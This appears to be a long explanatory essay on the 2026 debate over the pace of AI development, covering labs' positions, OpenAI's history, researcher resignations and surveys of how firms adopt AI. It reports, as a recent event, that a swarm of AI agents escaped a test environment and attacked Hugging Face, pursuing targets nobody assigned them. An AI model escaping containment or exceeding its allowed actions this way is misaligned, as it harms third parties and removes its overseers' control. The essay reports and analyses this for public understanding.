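# The dispute over AI between firms that embed it fast and researchers who fear losing control of it

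## What is the dispute, and who is on each side?

The dispute over the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is about how quickly companies should develop AI systems and build them into ordinary work, when many of the people who study those systems fear losing control of them. Accounts of the dispute usually put firms, which are hurrying to gain an advantage or avoid falling behind, on one side and worried researchers on the other.

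The dispute gained wide public attention in September 2026. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* recounts that in July a swarm of AI systems from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on, did not.

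### From training to daily work

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training. A computer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program does well on its training data. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and the companies that train them, called frontier labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's xAI (also known as SpaceXAI).

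Training begins with pretraining, the stage Coxon worked on. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* describes it as the computationally intensive phase that gives a model its base knowledge. In later stages, the model attempts tasks and the lab reinforces behaviour that scores well, a method called reinforcement learning. The lab then tests the model, and its staff usually use it before customers do.

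Deployment means putting a model to use, either internally, where only the developer uses it, or externally, where customers do. The distinction matters because a model can do damage before any customer gets it, as OpenAI's did in July. A lab can also stop at several points in the process. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks and then gave the model to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express. Meta delayed the release of its Muse model from April to September, citing safety.

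An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a terminal to carry out many steps by itself. A chatbot can suggest a fix for a faulty program, but a person has to make it, whereas an agent opens the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The agent gets more done, but its mistakes take effect without anyone reading them first.

To embed AI is to build it into a firm's products, code and decisions so that the firm's work depends on it. An insurer whose clerks polish letters with a chatbot has not embedded much. If the insurer routes every claim through a model, it has, and it can no longer switch the model off on a Friday afternoon. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had this dependence in mind when he wrote, in a post that The Indian Express quotes, that organisations should be able to put their own knowledge into models they control without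 relying on a single provider. (Microsoft sells the means of doing so.)

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* adds human values to the definition, which is a harder goal because a user may intend something that violates those values. Safeguards (testing, filters, limits on access, monitoring and security) limit harm from a model whether or not alignment has worked, so a lab with a badly aligned model has to rely on them.

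### How fast, and who decides?

The dispute is about how fast companies should build AI and put it to use, and who should be able to hold it back.

Companies can develop AI at one speed and deploy it at another, a distinction the public argument tends to blur. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" of the most advanced work and in the same week asked the industry to spread AI's benefits faster. Zuckerberg wants quick progress in products that people use, but he also says Meta will spend most of its computing power on serving people. He advises other labs against racing towards recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* reports that his AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called that race "one of the riskiest pathways" to losing control. Amodei fears the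 same loop, and his company, Anthropic, disagrees with Meta much less about the danger than about what anyone outside a lab should do about it.

People who want the same speed disagree about who should decide it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, supports the labs' plans to slow themselves but rejects regulation as a condition. Amodei wants governments involved, partly because competition law may forbid rivals to agree on a common pace. Altman also welcomes federal rules but sees no need to wait for them, or for an exemption from competition law, before starting. Musk would have competitors examine each other's new models for a week or two before release, reasoning that rivals have both the skill and the motive to find faults. Hassabis has proposed a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund. Max Tegmark, a physicist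 who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supports binding standards that would bar superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans, until developers can meet them. He set out that view in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025).

| Position | Holders | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Build and adopt fast, under market discipline | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), David Sacks (adviser to President Trump) | Each company sets its own pace, and customers and liability law punish those that ship unsafe products. |
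| Build, but pace it | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Labs keep improving their models, but more slowly than they could, so that safety work keeps up and outsiders can check it. |
| Do not build superintelligence now | Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute), Jacob Coxon (formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic) | Tegmark wants no superintelligence until it can meet agreed safety standards; Coxon wants pacing agreements and perhaps a temporary ban on improving capabilities. |
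| Doubt that the feared systems are near | Yann LeCun (a pioneer of neural networks), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (computer scientists) | LeCun wants research into designs other than today's language models; Narayanan and Kapoor want policy suited to a technology that spreads gradually. |
| Put present harms first | Timnit Gebru (AI ethics researcher), Emily Bender (linguist) | Companies should answer now for the harm their systems do to workers and to the people they misjudge. |

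Some of these people fit their row loosely. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"* reports Huang's call for speed, but he has also said that companies should never move so fast that they release unsafe products, and that a company should stop and get things right if it feels its product is out of control. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports that he sees the choice between speed and safety as a false one. Huang is in his row because he rejects new law. Sacks is there for the same reason, although on speed alone he could be in Amodei's row.

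Coxon is harder to assign to a side. In his resignation thread, he did not ask for a permanent prohibition. He was optimistic that American labs could agree on a pace, but less optimistic about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban. He is therefore close to Amodei on remedies, but the two differ over whether Anthropic should be in the race at all. Coxon called taking part a "hubristic gamble" for a private company.

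### Why "firms against researchers" is too simple

The loudest warnings come from people with something to sell. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Anthropic's chief executive asked everyone to slow down, the company was leading the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Huang had already given a cruder explanation, telling a conference in San Francisco that AI labs stress security problems because they plan to sell security products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, saw a cartel forming, in which a few dominant firms were asking for permission to bend competition rules and write the standards for everyone else.

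These charges differ in strength. Huang's would explain why a lab might play up the risk of hacking, but it does little to explain warnings about extinction, which are unlikely to attract customers. Huang also earns more when the labs build faster. Gomez objects to the remedy, and his objection would hold even if the danger were real. Karpf's would too, because he is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine and still does not want the AI industry to police itself.

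A commercial motive also cannot explain why some people inside the labs say the same things and gain nothing by it. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. (He also told an interviewer that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure would do later.) The day after he resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The figure is his personal estimate,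 not a measurement, but his agreement with Coxon is strong evidence that the fear is shared within frontier labs, even by someone in charge of alignment.

Employees have signed collective statements too. Staff at OpenAI signed a petition for SB 1047, a 2024 Californian AI safety bill that their employer opposed. An apparent OpenAI employee, replying to Tegmark's post, said they knew of no one who had faced pushback for signing. But someone at one of the top companies told Tegmark that he would sign a call against superintelligence if he weren't worried about his career. Public signatures probably understate the dissent inside the labs, though nobody can say by how much.

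Researchers outside the labs also disagree with one another. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both prominent in the field, signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has dismissed the fear behind the letter. Gebru and Bender objected to it on different grounds, arguing that talk of future machine minds distracts from what companies are doing to people now.

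Another group is the firms that only buy AI, such as insurers, hospitals and software companies. Hardly anyone in the table speaks for them. They do most of the embedding, and their purchases help fund the AI race, but the debate over whether to slow it has been largely among their suppliers.

### Tegmark's two groups

Intention may sort people better than occupation does. Tegmark divides those who already worry about AI into two camps. Camp A would "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is coming anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so they believe their own company or country should build it first. Camp B opposes racing because its members expect the race to end in uncontrollable machines, tyranny or extinction.

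In 2023 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did many people who wanted them to stop. A 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Tegmark invited the head of every American frontier lab to sign it, but none did.

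Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* drew a good deal of resistance in the replies, some of it from people who share his fear. One reader thought the distinction was real but disliked being asked to pick a side, which could turn two loose groups into factions. The same reader pointed out that "never build it" and "don't build it until it is safe" are different views, though Tegmark's scheme groups them together. Others answered that the difference has no practical effect yet, since both views call for a halt today.

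Another reader, whose own views illustrated the point, complained that a single bit of information is too little to describe what people think. This person had once wanted to build superintelligence before someone evil did, but gave that up after seeing how hard alignment is. They now supported Camp B while doing alignment work meant for a world in which Camp B fails. Someone else proposed a third group for people who are unsure which effort will work and want both to have resources. A sceptic called that group fake because most who claim to belong to it end up supporting the race. Another reply took a coherent position that is hard to place in either camp, arguing that one should try for global coordination, invest in safety in case it fails, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone.

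Not everyone who refused to sign wanted to race. The apparent OpenAI employee declined because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of where work on it begins and other AI research ends, and because a ban might drive development into secrecy. One supporter replied that the statement need not lead to a law, since biologists in 1975 held back from certain recombinant DNA experiments by consensus alone. A signatory of the 2023 declaration objected to the condition of public support because the public had once opposed good things such as seat belts and the smallpox vaccine. A reader who leaned towards Camp A found its opponents vague about politics, because they call for a treaty of unprecedented scope during a war in Europe and tension over Taiwan but leave the details to others.

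Tegmark observed in 2025 that Camp A tended to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B binding rules, but support for binding rules no longer shows which camp a person is in. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was asking for mandatory national safety requirements, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was outlining legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement.

The disagreement about racing has lasted better. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind, and he says Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. In the same essay he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", insists that authoritarian states must not get there first, and concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. That still puts him in Camp A as Tegmark words it. Coxon similarly wrote that his former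 colleagues at Anthropic understand the stakes and race because they trust no one else to act responsibly.

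## How did the dispute arise?

Several of the companies now racing to build advanced AI began as attempts to make its arrival safer. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which became public largely through the two men's later court case.

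Musk had already called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014. He later testified that OpenAI grew out of a conversation with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for putting human survival above that of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2015) that human-level AI could greatly benefit or damage society, and that a leading laboratory should be free to put everyone's interest above its own. They wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to a copy of the announcement posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording, but the version on OpenAI's website today lacks the word "safely".

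In its 2018 charter, OpenAI feared that the late stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But the charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough, and that commitment is hard to distinguish from racing. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that no longer included the promise to stop competing, Euronews (2026) reports.

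### The GPT-2 release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for several paragraphs. On familiar subjects about half of the results were reasonable, but the model sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes this decision as an experiment and says the lab was not sure it was right. The lab knew that others could rebuild the model, so at most it could gain time for a discussion about what to publish.

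Much of the field responded with ridicule. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can spread fake news too, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Another researcher complained that journalists had seen the large model's results early while no researcher he knew had. The Next Web reprinted both remarks. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, accused the lab of spreading fear and obstructing science, in a post that Packt Hub collected. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that people who work on AI policy largely welcomed the attempt to set norms for publishing, even if this particular model was not especially risky.

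OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then several groups had copied the work in whole or in part. In a survey by Cornell researchers during the delay, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, so withholding the full model offered very little protection. OpenAI's other partners showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

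吕 (2026), in *保安全还是保速度？* ("Protect safety or protect speed?"), reports that LeCun brought up GPT-2 again when Dario Amodei, who had worked on it, asked the industry to slow down in September 2026. LeCun suggested that people should laugh now as he had laughed in 2019. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI never claimed that GPT-2 was known to be dangerous, and the worry in 2019 was that people would misuse a text generator, not that they would lose control of it. Still, the 2019 episode gave sceptics a precedent they could use against any later warning.

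### Anthropic, ChatGPT and the pause letter

Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark all signed the GPT-2 announcement. In 2021 they were among those who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) notes that the company has presented itself as the more responsible lab ever since. Amodei describes its strategy as a middle way between refusing to build AI, which would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. Anthropic would build carefully, sell successfully and push rivals to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". The reasoning is close to Altman's in 2015, except that OpenAI was now one of the companies a more careful lab had to keep up with.

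OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said the board learned of the release on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). ChatGPT was immediately popular, and competitors hurried to respond. In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot, Bard, and a day later Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. Google's promotional material for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion when investors noticed. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model.

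A week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The letter listed propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control of civilisation among the risks. According to The Straits Times, it proposed that the labs spend the time agreeing on safety protocols that independent experts would audit. Musk signed the letter, and the newspaper counts more than 30,000 signatures in all.

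No frontier lab paused, and Musk himself launched xAI later that year to compete with OpenAI. The labs had a safety argument for continuing as well as a competitive motive. In a plan published shortly before the letter, OpenAI said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. By that reasoning, halting work on capabilities would also halt safety research. OpenAI added that safety should progress faster relative to capabilities than it had so far, but it did not commit to a particular speed.

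In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction, which listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the labs could sign it more easily than the March letter because it did not ask them to do anything. The statement made the fear respectable. It was also awkward for the lab heads who signed, because they were now on record as building something they thought might kill everyone.

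### The accelerationists

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied from the other side in October 2023 with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He argued that technology is the main source of growth and longer lives, and that AI can prevent so many deaths that delaying it kills people. Prospect sums up his charge as saying that anyone who slows AI down has blood on their hands. Andreessen listed "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the ideas holding progress back.

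He also associated himself with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos", gave e/acc its theory. Verdon argued that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, that life and markets both come from this tendency, and that civilisation should follow it by growing as fast as it can. He did not think intelligence had to stay human. In his view, nobody can control this process centrally, and the real danger comes from those who try, because they would put a powerful technology in a few hands.

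The argument from physics adds little to the case for speed, since a process can be natural and still end badly for the people in it. The argument that delay leads to deaths is much better, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes it seriously. But it favours speed only if the chance of catastrophe is small, because no one would benefit from AI if humanity went extinct. So Andreessen and the people he attacked disagreed mostly about how likely catastrophe was, although his manifesto reads as if they disagreed about whether to value human life.

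Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres placed both camps in one family of ideas, which includes transhumanism and longtermism (a concern for the welfare of the distant future). Prospect's columnist took up their criticism and called for more attention to existing systems, such as those that use biased data to decide on welfare benefits.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted against him, lost their board seats.

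Sworn testimony from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him. At the time, many people saw the dismissal as a conflict between directors who feared extinction and an executive who wanted to move fast. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, Fortune (2026) reports. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The co-founder Ilya Sutskever had sent the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to a deposition quoted by techyes, a mirror of The Verge's coverage. Sutskever later publicly regretted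 his part in the dismissal.

Nobody has shown that a dispute over a particular model or danger led the directors to remove Altman. The court did not decide whether they were right about him. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury found only that Musk had sued too late. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

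Safety was still relevant, though. A board can't do much to restrain its company's most important product if it learns of that product from social media. OpenAI's founders had given the non-profit's directors power over the business so that they could overrule commercial pressure. When the directors first used that power against the chief executive, pressure from staff and investors forced them to reverse the decision. During the crisis OpenAI discussed a merger with Anthropic, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026).

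### Governments turn to competitiveness

Governments had seemed ready to impose some restraint. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the same month as the OpenAI crisis. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

By the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the mood had changed. President Macron used the summit to advertise €109 billion of investment in French AI. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, which made American companies' lead look small. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and warned Europe against heavy regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Dario Amodei, the chief executive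 of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### The people who left

From 2024, a number of employees who had lost confidence in their companies quit publicly. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, but the blogger Agatha writes that the team never got it. Leike moved to Anthropic. Sutskever left OpenAI in the same week and then founded Safe Superintelligence, another lab that aimed to build AI more safely.

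The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against those who go public after other channels fail. Their grievance was that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement terms or risk losing shares they had already earned, a practice it dropped after the press exposed it.

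Several departures followed in February 2026, for different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left within a day of each other. My Privacy Blog quotes Ba predicting that AI would soon be improving itself, but also cheerfully forecasting hundredfold productivity. The blog overstates the protest by grouping these exits into a "safety exodus" with those of an earlier co-founder who left for health reasons and another who had joined OpenAI.

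Josh Engels worked on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, and had been a doctoral student in Max Tegmark's group. He left the company in August 2026. He said labs were pursuing recursive self-improvement without knowing how to make AI safe enough for it, and that he saw a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years.

Jacob Coxon followed on 8 September. He criticized OpenAI's staff more harshly than Anthropic's, writing that people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He also claimed that executives who speak sensibly to the press express fear in private, according to Axios (*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

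Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why, given that others had issued much the same warning before. Timing must be part of the answer, since the Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks earlier. Coxon also came from Anthropic, the lab with the best reputation for safety, and people still working there publicly agreed with him. They included Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead separate safety teams. Marks wrote that concern among employees rose with seniority, and that researchers had only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Hubinger added, in a reply that NDTV quotes, that he considers the risk from present models low but fears what self-improvement may produce.

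Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do. That is a fair criticism for the general public, but Coxon was addressing researchers at the labs. He urged them to ask themselves whether to keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or to demand different conditions. In 2015, Altman had also started from the premise that AI development would happen anyway.

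### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for the slower pace that the labs had declined in 2023. He still thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that an extra year or two to study them before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the danger.

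Two developments made the matter urgent for Amodei. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents went after targets that nobody had given them. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults might exist within 6 to 12 months and could do catastrophic damage. Others had already raised similar concerns. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Six days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the race towards self-improvement risky and favoured binding rules.

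Amodei's account is persuasive about alignment experiments, which need models that can misbehave in interesting ways, but less so about the rest of what the 2023 letter asked for. Shared safety protocols and independent auditors don't depend on having a capable model to study, and they take years to set up. Amodei's own first step in 2026 was to give outside evaluators employee-like access at Anthropic, which the company could have started doing three years earlier.

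## Why do firms build AI into their work so quickly, and has it paid?

Both the frontier labs that sell AI and the firms that buy it are in a hurry to spread it. The labs have promised to spend enormous sums on computing, which they can pay for only if sales grow fast. The buyers, from insurers to software companies, hope to cut costs or fear that competitors will cut theirs first. Their money lets the labs train better models, and whenever a better model comes out, customers wonder whether a rival is already using it.

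### How many firms use AI

Published figures for the share of firms using AI in 2025 and 2026 range from under 10% to nearly 90%, mostly because the surveys use different questions and respondents.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about use "in any of its business functions", including work such as marketing and finance. Under the old question, adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, from just under 6% of firms to just under 10%, a rise of 3.9 percentage points, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note from the Federal Reserve. Under the new question, the rate was about 18% by the end of the year. Most of the apparent jump between the two series therefore comes from the change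 in wording. In manufacturing, the reported rate more than doubled between the old series and the new one.

On the new question, the share of US businesses using AI rose steadily from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the spring, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. By October the figure for the largest firms was 40.7%, averaged over six surveys, according to a chart in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Use varies as much by industry as by firm size, with about 40% of businesses in the information sector using AI in May, compared with 14% in retail.

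The Census figure counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the figure to 32%.

Surveys of managers produce much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The State of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), produced for the consulting firm McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people, about a third of them at companies with revenue above $1 billion. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through the bank's own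 training programme and so are unlikely to be typical.

| Who answered | What counted as using AI | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses, each counted once (December 2025) | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% | Allen |
| US workers (November 2025) | Generative AI, such as a chatbot, at work | 41%, and 12% daily | Allen |
| US executives, weighted by employees (November 2025) | Any AI use at the firm | 78% | Allen |
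| Executives in four countries | Active use by the firm | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| McKinsey's respondents (May to June 2026) | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Graduates of Goldman Sachs's programme (August 2026) | Use by the business | 86% | The Tribune |

Many firms also use AI without embedding it in their work. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues spent an average of 1.5 hours a week with AI. Only 15% of the small businesses in Goldman's survey had fully integrated it into their core operations. In McKinsey's survey, 44% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. The share scaling AI agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among the rest. So the firms that are coming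 to depend on AI are probably still a minority, though they include many of the largest employers.

### Why a firm adopts before it has proof

The most obvious motive is to cut costs. About 80% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations were pursuing efficiency through AI, and those who reported savings saw them most often in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing. Nearly a third (32%) said their organisation had decided not to buy some piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. Software companies lose sales when customers save money this way, so they too have a reason to adopt AI quickly.

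A simple example shows why fear of rivals leads even a firm that expects no lasting advantage to adopt AI. Suppose two competitors each sell the same product for 100 and spend 80 to make it. AI would cut that cost to 72, plus 3 for the AI itself.

| Situation | Price | Production cost | AI cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm uses AI | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| A firm adopts alone and the price holds | 100 | 72 | 3 | 25 |
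| Both adopt and the price falls | 95 | 72 | 3 | 20 |
| A firm refuses after the price has fallen | 95 | 80 | 0 | 15 |

At either price, a firm earns 5 more with AI than without it, because it saves 8 and pays 3. Each firm therefore adopts AI, and once competition has pushed the price down to 95, both earn what they earned at the start. Customers get 5 of the 8 saved, and the AI company gets 3. If the price fell to 93 instead, both firms would earn 18, less than before AI existed, but each would still earn more by adopting AI than by refusing it.

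The example assumes that AI works, which a manager usually can't know in advance. If AI saves 8 when it works and nothing when it doesn't, adopting it is worth an average of 8 times the chance of success, minus the 3 it costs. That is positive whenever the chance is better than three in eight, so a manager can be right to buy AI even while thinking it will probably fail.

Another reason not to wait is that developers may get more out of AI with practice. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company through 28 months in which AI took over most of its coding. Developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level three months after they started using AI, and about twice that level after nine. A competitor that waited for proof would start gaining from practice later. But the models also improved during those months, and He and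 colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better tools, which weakens this argument. If better tools caused most of the increase, a latecomer would catch up quickly.

Investors add pressure, although the evidence is indirect. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pushed to present AI as an efficiency measure, which might also inflate their survey answers. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

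Some managers now require their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Shopify, which makes software for online shops, declared effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and its chief executive said that teams wanting to hire must first show that AI could not do the job. Later that year the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who had not taken up AI coding tools. A study by He and colleagues mentions both cases and follows a third company, whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months. By 2026 some companies were also counting employees' use of AI in performance reviews. McKinsey's survey found this practice more often at the firms that reported the biggest gains.

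At the company He and colleagues studied, output hardly changed when the order to use AI tools arrived, but it rose when each developer began using them. Most developers began in the wave of adoption that the order set off.

### Why the labs can't wait either

A lab has to reserve chips and data centres before it knows how many customers will want its next model. Anthropic has committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing with partners that include Amazon and Google, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At the end of October its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, so the commitments equal about eleven years of sales at that rate. Anthropic can afford them only if its revenue keeps growing.

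Anthropic's revenue has grown so far. It was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $16.3 billion that WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports for the whole first half of the year. In September, 11,900 customers were each bringing in at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. But the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, as it earned less revenue for each dollar it spent on computing.

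OpenAI's finances are harder to establish because its shares are not listed. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. Axios had already put annualised revenue near $70 billion in September. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and either at least one is wrong or they count different things.

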